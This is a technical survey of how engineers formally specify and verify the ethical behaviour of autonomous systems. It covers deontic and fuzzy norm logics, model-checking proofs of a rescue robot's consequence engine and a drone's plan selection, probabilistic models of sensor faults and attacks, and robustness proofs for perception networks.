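∀i □(σ(x,i) → ◇P(β(x,i)))

Here x is the system, i is a person, σ means that the system labels the person a likely reoffender, and β means that the person can appeal. The formula means that, for every person, at all times, if the system labels that person a likely reoffender, then an appeal is permissible now or at some later time.

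"Eventually" has no deadline, so a right to appeal after 30 years would satisfy the formula. An engineer can add a deadline only by counting individual time steps, whereas in a SLEEC rule she can write "within 4 minutes". The order of the symbols also changes the meaning. For the hole robot, O◇(step in) means that the robot is obliged to step in eventually, while ◇O(step in) means that it will eventually be obliged to step in.

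The word "until" can also cause mistakes. An engineer might write Rule B as "coming close is forbidden until she withdraws her request". In this logic, an "until" formula is true only if the second part eventually happens, so the requirement would fail if she never withdrew her request, even if the robot always kept away from her.

Priya T.V. and Rao used Z3, an automated solver, to check COMPAS and a loan prediction system against five properties each. They report that COMPAS satisfied two and the loan system three. The checks covered recorded decisions in example datasets, and neither system is a robot. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) instead presents a method that checks whether a learning agent's decision policy gives it the right obligations, and can modify the policy if it does not.

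Some of the formulas do not match the English sentences next to them. One formula, ¬P(η → σ), is meant to forbid COMPAS from labelling people as reoffenders on the basis of sensitive attributes such as race. Here η means that the system considers those attributes, and σ means that it labels the person a reoffender. By the paper's definitions, the formula is equivalent to O(η ∧ ¬σ), an obligation to consider everyone's sensitive attributes and label nobody a reoffender. COMPAS failed this property, but a system that ignored race would also fail it, so the failure is not evidence of discrimination.

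A requirement can also be too easy to satisfy. The loan system's duty to give every applicant a decision is written as "approve or not approve". A system that never replied to anyone would satisfy it, since not replying is one way of not approving. Solvers don't catch mistakes like these, so somebody has to translate each formula back into words and test it on a system that should obviously fail.

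The logic also cannot represent dilemmas, in which two real duties clash, or express which duty matters more. It assumes that at least one acceptable option always exists, so "the robot must step in" and "the robot must not step in" cannot both be true. An engineer who writes Rules A and B without an exception will get a contradiction when the voice fails, which is a useful warning. Priya T.V. and Rao leave dilemmas and priorities to future work.

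### Norms that hold to a degree

In all these notations, a condition such as "near the hole" is either true or false. The fuzzy logic that Dyoub and Lisi use for their ethical rules allows degrees in between. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, apply fuzzy logic to a healthcare robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed. If she is undressed but highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway. They also replace "unless" with "if, then, else", because they find "unless" logically ambiguous.

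The robot decides whether the user is dressed by adding up scores that she has chosen for different kinds of clothing. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers score 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, so wearing both counts as dressed. The robot estimates her distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each combination of readings, such as old age with everything else high, corresponds to low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. The robot weights each combination's value by how well its worst-fitting reading matches, then takes the weighted average.

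Their example produces a distress score of 0.635, which would result from weights of 0.55 for medium distress and 0.45 for high (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635). This exceeds the 0.6 threshold for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains on an undressed user, even though with these weights the readings fit medium distress slightly better than high. The robot must still either open the curtains or not, and the ethical decision lies largely in the choice of 0.6. Near that threshold, a small error in the heart-rate reading could reverse the robot's action.

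Degrees are more useful when the action itself can vary. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes turning each norm into a function that measures how fully the robot complies, to be used alongside verdicts of permitted, forbidden or obligatory. Under a graded Rule B, keeping two metres away might count as full compliance, one metre as 0.5 and 20 centimetres as 0.1. When the robot has to block someone's path, it could choose the position that intrudes on her least. The yes-or-no version of Rule B can't guide that choice, because once the exception applies, it places no limit on how close the robot comes.

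Assadi and Inverardi emphasise that a fuzzy degree is not a probability. In winter the user is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but only the sundress makes her dressed. Similarly, a distress score of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60 per cent chance that she is distressed, and it does not indicate whether the readings behind it are right.

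## Proving that the decision component follows its rules

Once people have agreed on a set of rules and a tool has found no conflicts in them, a programmer still has to write the program that applies them. Reversing a single comparison can turn "choose the action that harms her least" into "choose the action that harms her most". The consequence engine of Winfield and colleagues, which governs the hole robot, is a good test of how far engineers can rule out such mistakes. Researchers have tried the engine on real robots and proved theorems about a rewritten version.

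### How the engine scores harm

For each action it simulates, the engine scores the danger of the predicted result, once for the robot and once for the person. In the worked example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. The four actions then score as follows:

| Robot's action | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
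| Move right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The person's scores differ, so the engine chooses based on her safety. Her lowest score is 4, and the engine selects the move to the right, although the robot would be safer turning left or standing still.

On the real robot, Winfield and colleagues gave the engine more choices than these four. They laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a square metre around the hole and the goal, and treated a move to each point as one action. Their simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so the engine could simulate 30 ten-second actions in half a second. They also replaced the simple rule with a sum of two functions. One draws the robot towards its goal, and the other draws it more strongly towards anyone in imminent danger.

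### Trials with small robots

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was virtual, and a second e-puck stood in for the person. This robot could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, so the ethical robot rescued it by getting in its way and making it swerve.

With one "person" in the arena, the robot diverted it from the hole every time. When two headed for the hole from the same distance, the robot saved at least one in about 19 of 33 runs (58 per cent), including about 3 (9 per cent) in which it saved both. It saved nobody in the other 14. In one of those, the engine gave neither "person" priority, and the robot tried to reach both until it was too late to reach either.

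Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes behind the 58 per cent figure to noise, so it doesn't measure how well the robot handles a dilemma. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one "person" first and the robot went to help it. A rule for choosing between the two would probably have saved more of them, but the researchers left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

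The trials show that a simple robot can predict and prevent harm in real time under favourable conditions. An external tracking system supplied the positions, and a laptop ran the simulations. The programmers had put the layout of the arena into the simulator beforehand, so the robot could not have responded if somebody had moved the hole.

### A version that a model checker can search

Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that the engine makes the choices its designers intended. They used AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, which make their own decisions. AJPF runs a Java program, and whenever the program could continue in more than one way, AJPF follows one path to the end, then goes back and tries the others.

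The e-pucks ran a Python program in which the ethical reasoning was closely tied to the rest of the robot's control. Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote a new, separate engine in a small language of their own that runs on Java. Their proofs apply to this engine, not to the e-pucks' Python program.

The new engine works through a list of those it has to protect, in order of priority, with people first and the robot second. For each entry *h* on the list, it keeps only the actions that are least bad for *h*:

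best(*h*, *A*) = { *a* in *A* : *s*(*a*, *h*) ≤ *s*(*a*′, *h*) for every *a*′ in *A* }

Here *A* is the set of actions still under consideration, and *s*(*a*, *h*) is the sum of the severity scores of everything the engine predicts will happen to *h* if the robot does *a*. The engine first computes best(people, *A*), then applies the same filter for the robot to the remaining actions. Of the actions that pass both filters, the ordinary controller picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

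This differs slightly from the original rule. Suppose two actions reduce the person's score to 4, but one also takes the robot into the hole. The original rule passes both actions to the controller, while the new engine discards the one that destroys the robot.

The sum can give unwelcome results when several people are at risk, because the engine treats them as one entry on the list and adds up their scores. If a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, bumping into two people scores 8, so the engine would do that rather than let one person fall. Bumping into three scores 12, so the engine would let someone fall into the hole to spare three others a bump. Few people would want this, but an engine that does it can still be proved to minimise the sum. With one person at risk, only the order of the scores matters, and a collision could score 9 without changing the engine's choice.

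### The proof that failed and the one that succeeded

AJPF can only search a finite number of situations, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two people start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each person has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF could not confirm that nobody ever falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a person about to step into it. The robot moves in a straight line, so it would fall in before reaching her, and no change to the engine's rules would help her at that point.

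Dennis and colleagues then proved a weaker property, which in symbols is:

□((B(danger) ∧ B(path)) → □¬B(fallen))

B means "the robot believes". The formula means that whenever the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never afterwards believe that she has fallen into the hole. This was proved separately for each of the two people.

Both proofs succeeded, which is surprising. If both people step towards the hole at once, the robot can only go to one of them, so the property should fail for the other. Dennis and colleagues trace the result to a quirk of the grid. The robot's first move is always to the far corner, and whenever both people were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and the second person. The robot then believed that it had no safe path to her, which made the condition in the formula false. Such a formula is true whenever its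 condition is false, so the property held for her even in runs where she fell.

Dennis and colleagues exported their model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They found that the first person never falls, while the second falls with a probability of 0.71875. This is exactly 23/32, the kind of fraction that a few tosses of a fair coin produce.

This figure neither confirms nor contradicts the results of the e-puck trials, and the difference between them does not show which robot makes better choices, because the two setups differ. Since the first person never falls, the grid robot saves at least one person in every run, and it saves both in about 28 per cent of runs. The e-puck saved at least one in 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. The grid robot can cross the whole arena in one step, and its people move or wait at random. The e-puck had to drive to its "people",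 who advanced steadily, and the outcome depended on small differences in when and in which direction they set off.

The second person's falls also show a limit of the engine unrelated to mistaken beliefs. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine evaluates only one action at a time and cannot detect that an action may leave it with only bad options later. At the first step nobody is in danger yet, so the engine allows every harmless move, and the controller picks the corner nearest the goal. Each choice follows the rule, but this first move puts the hole between the robot and the second person, which is the main reason she falls so often.

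### Taking the world out of the proof

The grid is a crude model of the world, and a proof about it depends on its particular details. Dennis and colleagues therefore also tested the engine by itself, without the grid, the hole or the people. They had it choose among four abstract actions, *a*₁ to *a*₄, and supplied the predictions themselves.

Each action has four possible predictions: a person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a person is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. Each prediction may be present or absent independently of the others, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations for one action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four actions. AJPF explored all of them, including many that could never occur near a real hole.

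Dennis and colleagues proved that if the engine selects *a*₁ and predicts that a person will fall as a result, it predicts that a person will fall whichever other action the robot takes. They also proved that if the engine selects an action that sends the robot into the hole, it predicts that under every other action either the robot will still fall, or a person will fall or be in a collision.

This kind of check can catch errors that trials with the hole would miss. Suppose a programmer mistakenly adds the robot's score to the person's and selects the lowest total. In the original example, the totals are 10 for turning left, 20 for going straight ahead, 8 for moving right and 10 for standing still, so the faulty engine correctly moves right. But in one of the 65,536 combinations, *a*₁ lets a person fall and leaves the robot unharmed, while each of the other actions sends the robot into the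 hole but causes only a collision for a person. The totals are 10 for *a*₁ and 14 for each of the others, so the faulty engine selects *a*₁ and the model checker reports the error.

### A correct choice from a false prediction

Working through the choice in the first table by hand shows how such a proof benefits the person. The people filter compares 10, 10, 4 and 10, and keeps only the move to the right. This leaves the robot filter with one option, so the robot moves right and bumps into the person, and she does not fall.

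Now suppose that she is walking on a line that passes just beside the hole. The e-puck's engine predicted people's movements on the assumption that they keep going in a straight line at their present speed. An engine with the same assumption predicts that she will walk safely past. Just after the engine has run, she notices a friend on the other side of the hole and turns towards him. She is 60 centimetres from the edge and walking at 1.4 metres a second, so she covers 70 centimetres before the engine runs again.

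| Robot's action | Robot's predicted score | Person's predicted score | Person's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Move right | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The people filter now discards the move to the right, because it is the only action that the engine predicts will hurt her. The robot filter discards going straight ahead. Turning left and standing still remain, and the controller chooses to turn left because that brings the robot closer to its goal. She falls, although a move to the right would have stopped her.

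The engine has obeyed its rule. The property that Dennis and colleagues proved applies only when the engine selects an action that is predicted to end in a person's fall, and this action was not. AJPF would have checked this same combination of predictions and reported no violation.

The guarantee is therefore belief-relative. Let *P* be the engine's predictions, *W* what would really happen, and Best(*X*) the actions that the rule prefers given outcomes *X*. The proof shows that the engine's choice is in Best(*P*) for every possible *P*, but the person needs it to be in Best(*W*). That follows if every action in Best(*P*) is also in Best(*W*), which depends on the sensors and the simulator and cannot be established by work on the engine.

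The predictions don't have to be perfect, though. If the engine predicts a collision on the right but the person would stop just in time, it still makes the same choice as it would with a correct prediction. Only errors that change which action ranks highest can do harm. Winfield and colleagues also point out that their engine starts again every half-second, so its errors shrink as the robot gets closer to the person. If she had turned two metres from the edge, the next run would have detected the danger, perhaps in time for the robot to reach her.

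The formula proved for the grid has a further weakness, because its conclusion is also about what the robot believes. The proof shows that the robot will never *believe* the person has fallen. On the grid this makes no difference, since the robot receives correct information about everyone. But a real robot whose camera failed at the wrong moment could satisfy the formula even though the person had fallen into the hole.

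A belief-relative guarantee still helps whoever has to approve the robot or investigate an accident. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that certification must sometimes consider why a system acted as well as what it did. They compare a car that breaks the speed limit because it is wrong about the limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the best way to avoid an accident. The first car needs better information, while the second car's behaviour gives a reason to examine its rules. Given a proof that the engine follows its rule, an investigator of the fall can start by checking the prediction.

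### When every plan breaks a rule

An unmanned aircraft may run out of acceptable plans, whereas the hole robot can always at least stand still. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, presents a decision-making program for such an aircraft. In ordinary flight, the program uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, and the researchers assume that these plans are ethical. If no plan applies, or the one it tried has not worked, the program requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the program selects the least bad plan.

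In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, while a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. The designers have ranked the concerns from 1 to 4, with 4 the most serious. The planner offers three routes:

- turn left, which may damage the aircraft itself (1) and hit the runway lights (2);
- turn right, which may damage the aircraft itself (1) and hit a member of the airport staff (3);
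- continue straight on, which may hit the manned aircraft (4).

The program turns left. It compares each plan's most serious violation first, and compares the others only to break a tie. In another example, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land in a field with power lines, in a field with people or on an empty road. The field with people is the worst option, because hitting people ranks 5 in this case. The other two options endanger critical infrastructure, which ranks 4. The program chooses the road, because landing in the field with power lines also risks a collision with objects on the ground, which ranks 3.

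Under this ordering, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more serious one, which avoids the problem of three bumps outweighing a fall. But a plan that is certain to wreck the aircraft and a row of lights ranks above one with a remote chance of hitting a person, because the program checks only whether a plan may violate a concern, not how likely or severe the violation is.

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check a third example, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the unmanned aircraft's turns. The legal response, turning right, has already failed. The planner then offers a left turn, which violates concern 2 (the turn-right rule), an emergency landing, which violates concerns 2, 3 and 4, and a return to base, which violates only concern 4, the most serious. AJPF let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan could succeed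 or fail. The researchers proved four properties, one for each concern, which together show that if the selected plan violates a concern, every plan not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

The four properties don't quite prove that the program always picks the best plan. Once the left turn has failed, returning to base is better than an emergency landing, because both may end in a collision with an aircraft and the landing violates two further concerns. But a faulty program that chose the landing would also pass all four checks, since the return to base contains a violation of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of this kind can prove that the program always makes the most ethical choice.

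These proofs also depend on the program's beliefs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, describe the result as a proof that the program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner hasn't detected a second member of staff standing among the runway lights, it will label the left turn as a risk to property alone, and the program, following its rules, will select that turn and run the person over. The program also can't choose the best plan if the planner leaves it off the list.

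The ranking also depends on the phase of flight, since moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground. The prototype assumes that its designers know all the phases and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two phases overlap, concern X may outrank Y in one and Z may outrank Y in the other, which leaves the program no basis for choosing between a plan that violates X and one that violates Z.

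### Proving more about the program on the robot

All these proofs are about programs written for verification. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tried to get closer to the code that controls a real robot. They had learned from the 2015 proof how hard it is to extract an accurate model by hand from a Python program in which everything is intertwined. So they wrote a Python library that keeps the ethical rules separate, and software that automatically translates those rules into a form AJPF can check.

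The robots were two NAOs, which are small humanoids, and one of them played the person. Bremner and colleagues adopted Asimov's three laws of robotics because they are simple and well known, not because they considered them a workable ethical code. The other robot compares its possible tasks first by how close they let the person come to danger, then by how well they fulfil any human command, then by the danger to itself. If every task it is considering would put the person at risk, it adds three more, each of which would take it to a point where it could intercept her.

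These experiments repeated earlier ones by Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), whose robot had combined its predictions into a single desirability score. In the new version, the robot walked towards a dangerous object when the "person", played by another robot, ordered it to. If the "person" headed for danger, the robot abandoned the order and went to intercept the "person", with the advantage of walking about twice as fast. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative run for each of five set-ups, so the experiments demonstrate the behaviour but don't measure how often it succeeds.

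For the proofs, the researchers again disconnected the decision component from the world. AJPF supplied every possible result for each comparison: the first task is safer for the person, the second is safer, or there is no significant difference. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and each of Asimov's laws took less than a minute to prove. With three tasks, the search was so large that they stopped it after a week.

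The unrestricted search also included cases in which the program was given the information that task 1 was better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task is then the best, so the program selects none, and AJPF quickly found this counterexample to the claim that the robot always chooses a task. Bremner and colleagues assumed that such cycles do not occur, and gave informal proofs that real distances cannot produce them. The three-task model then had 1,708,076 states, over 1,400 times as many as the two-task model, and each law took between 64 and 77 hours to prove.

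They consider three tasks enough because the robot adds three when it detects danger. But in their rescue experiment, the robot compared five: two objects it could walk to and three interception points. The search did not cover that case, though an argument by hand could probably extend the result to five, since a comparison without cycles always has a best option.

The printed formula for Asimov's first law has the two tasks the wrong way round. Taken literally, it forbids the robot from selecting a task on the grounds that it is safer for the person. This is presumably a misprint, since the program would have failed verification against this formula and the explanation in words has the tasks in the right order. A reader who relied only on the formula and the word "verified" would misunderstand what the robot does.

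A more important gap is that the proofs don't check the distance thresholds used to judge safety. The program treats two tasks as equally safe for the person if both keep her beyond a certain distance from danger, which was 1.5 metres in most of the experiments. AJPF is given only the results of these comparisons, not the threshold. If somebody set the threshold to zero, the robot would treat every task as safe enough for her and would never look for a way to intercept her. All three laws would still pass verification, because "no significant difference" is one of the results the proofs allow for. Bremner and colleagues recognise that the thresholds are part of the robot's ethical behaviour. The proofs cover the order of its priorities, but people must still choose and test the thresholds.

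### Which properties are worth proving

In all this work, the researchers chose a ranking and then proved that a program follows it. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, ask what else an ethical machine should satisfy. Some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and Dennis and Fisher argue that collecting stakeholders' values is not enough to guarantee that the machine is correct. They identify two broad categories of ethical property in their earlier work and challenge other researchers to approach the question more systematically. The case of the three bumps supports their argument about stakeholders' values. Everyone might agree that a fall is worse than a collision, and that fewer people should come to harm, without noticing that the scores let someone fall to prevent three collisions.

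Drechsler and Plump build on the work on plan selection and add strict rules to their ranked properties. Their software rejects an action that breaks a strict rule whenever an alternative breaks none, regardless of how the other consequences rank. They use non-discrimination as the example, since people may not want a robot to discriminate for the sake of convenience. For the hole robot, making "never touch a person" a strict rule would block every rescue, however highly the designers ranked the protection of life. The designers could still prove that the software enforces its strict rules, so they need to prove something about rescue as well.

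Drechsler and Plump report that Ghosh and Smith classify a system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use model checking to analyse how it behaves when its surroundings change or several agents interact, with a drone as their case study. This goes beyond the 2015 engine, which rates an outcome as equally bad in every context.

It remains unclear what a robot should do when its rules do not favour either of two actions, as when the e-puck could reach either of two "people". Drechsler and Plump's software leaves such ties to a person, which works while engineers are still designing the robot, but the robot has no time to ask when someone is about to fall into the hole. Designers can use the model checker beforehand to find the ties, and agree with the people affected whether the robot should go to the nearest person, choose at random or follow some other rule. They can then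 prove that it never hesitates between two people it believes it could save.

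## Adding sensor faults, deception and tampering to the model

A belief-relative guarantee does not show how often the robot's beliefs are wrong, as they were when the person turned towards her friend. To estimate the risk of such errors, engineers have to include faults and opponents in the model, and the estimate depends heavily on what they assume causes the errors.

### Three looks at the same danger

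Suppose the hole robot has three chances to detect that a person is in danger before it is too late to reach her. It steps in if it detects the danger at least once, so it fails her only if it misses the danger all three times. Whoever approves the robot allows at most one such failure in 1,000 dangerous approaches.

If each look independently misses the danger 5 per cent of the time, the probability that all three miss is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. At 10 per cent the probability is 0.001, which is only just acceptable, and at 20 per cent it is 0.008, eight times the limit.

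Now suppose that the looks fail only when dust covers the lens, which happens on 20 per cent of approaches and blinds all three. Each look still misses 20 per cent of the time, but all three now miss together, so the robot fails on 20 per cent of approaches, 25 times as often as with independent misses. Measuring each look separately would give the same 20 per cent miss rate in both cases, so the tests have to record whether the looks fail together.

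| What goes wrong | Chance that all three looks miss | Within the limit of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
| Each look misses 5% of the time, independently | 0.000125 | Yes |
| Each look misses 20% of the time, independently | 0.008 | No |
| One cause blinds all three looks 20% of the time | 0.2 | No |
| An opponent can blind the looks at will | 1 | No |

### Random faults and uncertain rates

The standard model for random faults is a Markov decision process, which describes a system that makes choices in a world where chance affects the results. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, rewards and a function P. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a question about safety, engineers can leave out the rewards and calculate the probability V(s) of reaching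 a bad state from state s:

V(s) = Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′. V is 1 once it is too late to save the person and 0 once the robot has detected the danger. At a 5 per cent miss rate, V is 0.05 with one look left, 0.0025 with two and 0.000125 with three.

We can also use the model to compare choices. If the robot replaced two of its three quick looks with one careful look that misses only 1 per cent of the time, the careful look and the remaining quick one would both miss with a probability of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which is higher than the probability that all three quick looks miss.

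The same approach works for a harsh setting if engineers know how often the hazards occur. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot that visits four waypoints while it faces random collisions, radiation spikes and energy loss. Engineers can vary the rate of radiation events and the probability of entering a forbidden zone, then recalculate the risk.

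Modellers often know a rate only roughly. An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability with a lower and an upper bound, and the calculation assumes the worst values within those bounds. If each look misses between 5 and 20 per cent of the time, the probability of three misses in a row is guaranteed to be at most 0.008. The robot then fails the requirement even if the true miss rate is 5 per cent.

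The probabilities cannot all take their worst values at once, because they must add up to 1. Suppose a look has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of missing the person, a 10 to 30 per cent chance of placing her wrongly and a 60 to 80 per cent chance of placing her correctly. The algorithm that Suilen and colleagues describe starts with the lower bounds, which add up to 75 per cent, and gives the remaining 25 points to the worst outcomes first. It raises the chance of missing her by 15 points, to its maximum of 20 per cent, and the chance of placing her wrongly by the other 10, also to 20 per cent. The chance of placing her correctly stays at 60 per cent.

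The usual definition requires the probability of any possible outcome to have a lower bound above zero. This excludes a camera that might be completely blind, because its chance of detecting the person on each look could be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent. Some statistical methods avoid this restriction.

Intervals also treat each state separately, so they cannot express that one dirty lens affects all three looks. If engineers know how often the lens gets dirty, they can add its condition to the state and set it with a single random step at the start. If they don't know, they can use a multi-environment Markov decision process, which is a finite set of ordinary processes with the same states and actions but different probabilities. The worst-case calculation uses one of these processes throughout. For the hole robot, one environment could be a lit mine, where all three looks miss with a probability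 of 0.000125, and another could be a dark mine, where they always miss.

Such models suit harsh settings but are harder to solve, partly because the best choice may depend on everything the robot has observed. After ten blank sensor readings in a row, for example, the robot has reason to suspect that it is in the dark. None of these models covers unforeseen situations, such as encountering an open umbrella, because nobody has included them among the states.

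### Opponents who choose the worst moment

An opponent has no fixed failure rate, because he acts when it suits him. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024) explains that a Markov decision process can include chance outcomes but not a person who acts strategically. A stochastic game can include both. In the turn-based version, as *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) defines it, each state belongs to one player, who chooses an action there, and chance then determines the next state. If σ is the robot's strategy and τ the opponent's, the lowest probability of failure that the robot can guarantee is:

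min over σ, max over τ, of Pr(all three looks miss)

If the opponent can blind every look, this probability is 1, whatever the robot does. If he can blind only one, the probability that the other two both miss is 0.0025, which still exceeds the limit. A fourth look would reduce this to 0.000125. The result therefore depends on how the designers have limited the opponent.

The risk of failure also depends on what the opponent can see. Suppose the robot has two cameras but can process only one image per look, and the opponent can dazzle one camera at a time. If he sees which camera the robot is using, he can blind every look. If they choose at the same moment, the robot can pick a camera at random, and he guesses correctly half the time. Each look then misses with a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and all three miss with a probability of about 0.145, which is far above the limit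 but much better than certain failure.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) covers games in which players choose simultaneously and the best strategy may have to be random. It replaces exact probabilities with intervals. When two players have opposite aims, the method assumes that the uncertainty always favours the opponent. The paper's software checks these games about as fast as games with exact probabilities. The method suits a robot that faces an opponent and has sensors whose error rates are known only approximately.

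A robot under attack may not know the true state, but standard stochastic games assume that every player knows it, as Elfar, Wang and Pajic (2019) point out in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*. They represent hidden information by delaying a player's actions, so that existing model checkers can analyse it, and apply the method to a drone under stealthy attack. Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks*, assume that the attacker observes everything while the defender has only beliefs about the state. Their algorithm computes a randomised strategy that reaches the goal with probability one despite worst-case sensor attacks. The hole robot would also have to meet a deadline, because it must detect the danger before the person falls.

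Sensor spoofing also happens outside the laboratory. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (2024) cites the Iranian military's capture of a US RQ-170 drone as an example, and studies when a defender should use a sensor the attacker does not know about.

### Measuring a learned sensor's errors

These calculations need error rates, which are hard to establish when a neural network interprets the camera's images. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) turn test data into deliberately cautious probability intervals. In their example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle brakes only if its network detects the obstacle.

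They first divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, such as 30 to 35 metres. For each bin, they calculate how often the network detected the obstacle and put a confidence interval around that rate, because the rate in a finite sample may differ from the true rate. To be 95 per cent confident that all the intervals are correct, they divide the remaining 5 per cent risk equally among the bins. With 40 bins, each interval can have at most a 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 probability of being wrong.

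Such an interval covers the average detection rate in a bin, but the rate changes as the car gets closer. The researchers fit a logistic curve to all the data, find how much it changes across the bin, and extend the interval by that amount in both directions. In their artificial test case, the detection probability is 50 per cent at 35 metres and 62 per cent at 30. If the confidence interval for this bin were 54 to 58 per cent, it would include neither value. Extending it by 12 points each way would give 42 to 70 per cent, which includes both.

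Cleaveland and colleagues combine these intervals with a cautious model of the car's motion and braking, then use PRISM to calculate bounds on the probability of avoiding a collision. They prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the bounds contain the true probability. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the network's real detection rate does. They report that this assumption largely held in their case studies.

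For a more realistic test, the researchers used the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 datapoints from 500 drives at 6 metres a second. In another 500 drives, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres a second and could brake. It crashed 330 times, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 62 to 70 per cent for the crash probability.

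The method's bounds contained this whole range at every bin width. The bounds from a simpler model that used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals never contained the true probability. Without the extra allowance for changes within a bin, the bounds were correct only for small bins.

A car that crashes two times in three is plainly unsafe, so the experiment tests the bounds rather than the design. Even correct bounds can be too wide to be useful, especially with large bins, and a robot that meets an approval limit might then be rejected.

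The method does not solve the dirty-lens problem either. In the braking model, the detection probability depends on distance, so the model cannot represent fog that hides the obstacle throughout one approach but not the next. Engineers would have to add fog to the model's state and collect data in foggy conditions. The data also cover a Prius in a simulator, so they are of little use for predicting how well the network would detect a person under an umbrella.

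### Proving that small changes do not fool the network

A robustness proof covers an opponent who can alter an image slightly. It shows that the network gives the same answer for every image close to a given one. If x₀ is the original image, f is the network and ε is the largest change he can make to any pixel, the property is:

f(x) = f(x₀) whenever |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Tests can find individual images that fool the network, but they cannot cover the whole continuous range of altered images.

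One way to prove the property is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a simple network takes two pixel values, a and b, and reports a person when the score 2a − b is greater than 0.5. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.9. If the opponent can change each pixel by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The score then lies between 0.6 and 1.2, so the network always reports a person. If the opponent can change each pixel by up to 0.2, the score can fall to 0.3, and the network can miss the person.

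In a larger network, the calculated ranges can become wider than the ranges of values that can occur. Suppose two units both pass on the value a, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if the method records only that each unit lies between 0.5 and 0.7, it calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Many such overestimates can prevent it from proving that a robust network is robust.

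More precise methods need more computation, which becomes a serious problem when engineers verify the camera, the network and the moving robot together. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes such pixel-level verification as difficult to scale. It adds that bounds based only on data are often overly conservative, which is one reason researchers now combine the two approaches.

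A successful robustness proof still covers little of what could happen near the hole. It applies only to changes around one image, while the camera keeps recording new ones. It also shows only that the network's answer stays the same, so if the network misses the person in the original image, it will miss her in all the altered ones too. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, and a printed coat, a dazzling light or an umbrella can change many pixels by much more than ε.

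### When outcomes and moral theories are both uncertain

Even if the robot knows the probabilities, people may disagree about what it should do. If the person has a 50 per cent chance of falling, stepping in prevents a possible fall but guarantees a bump. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for such cases. It extends the Markov decision process with a set of moral theories and a ranking of them that allows ties.

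The planner uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which people judge a decision by imagining how they would look back on it after each possible outcome. For example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has no reason for regret, because it knowingly accepted that risk, whereas if it makes the beauty product, it has missed a chance to save lives.

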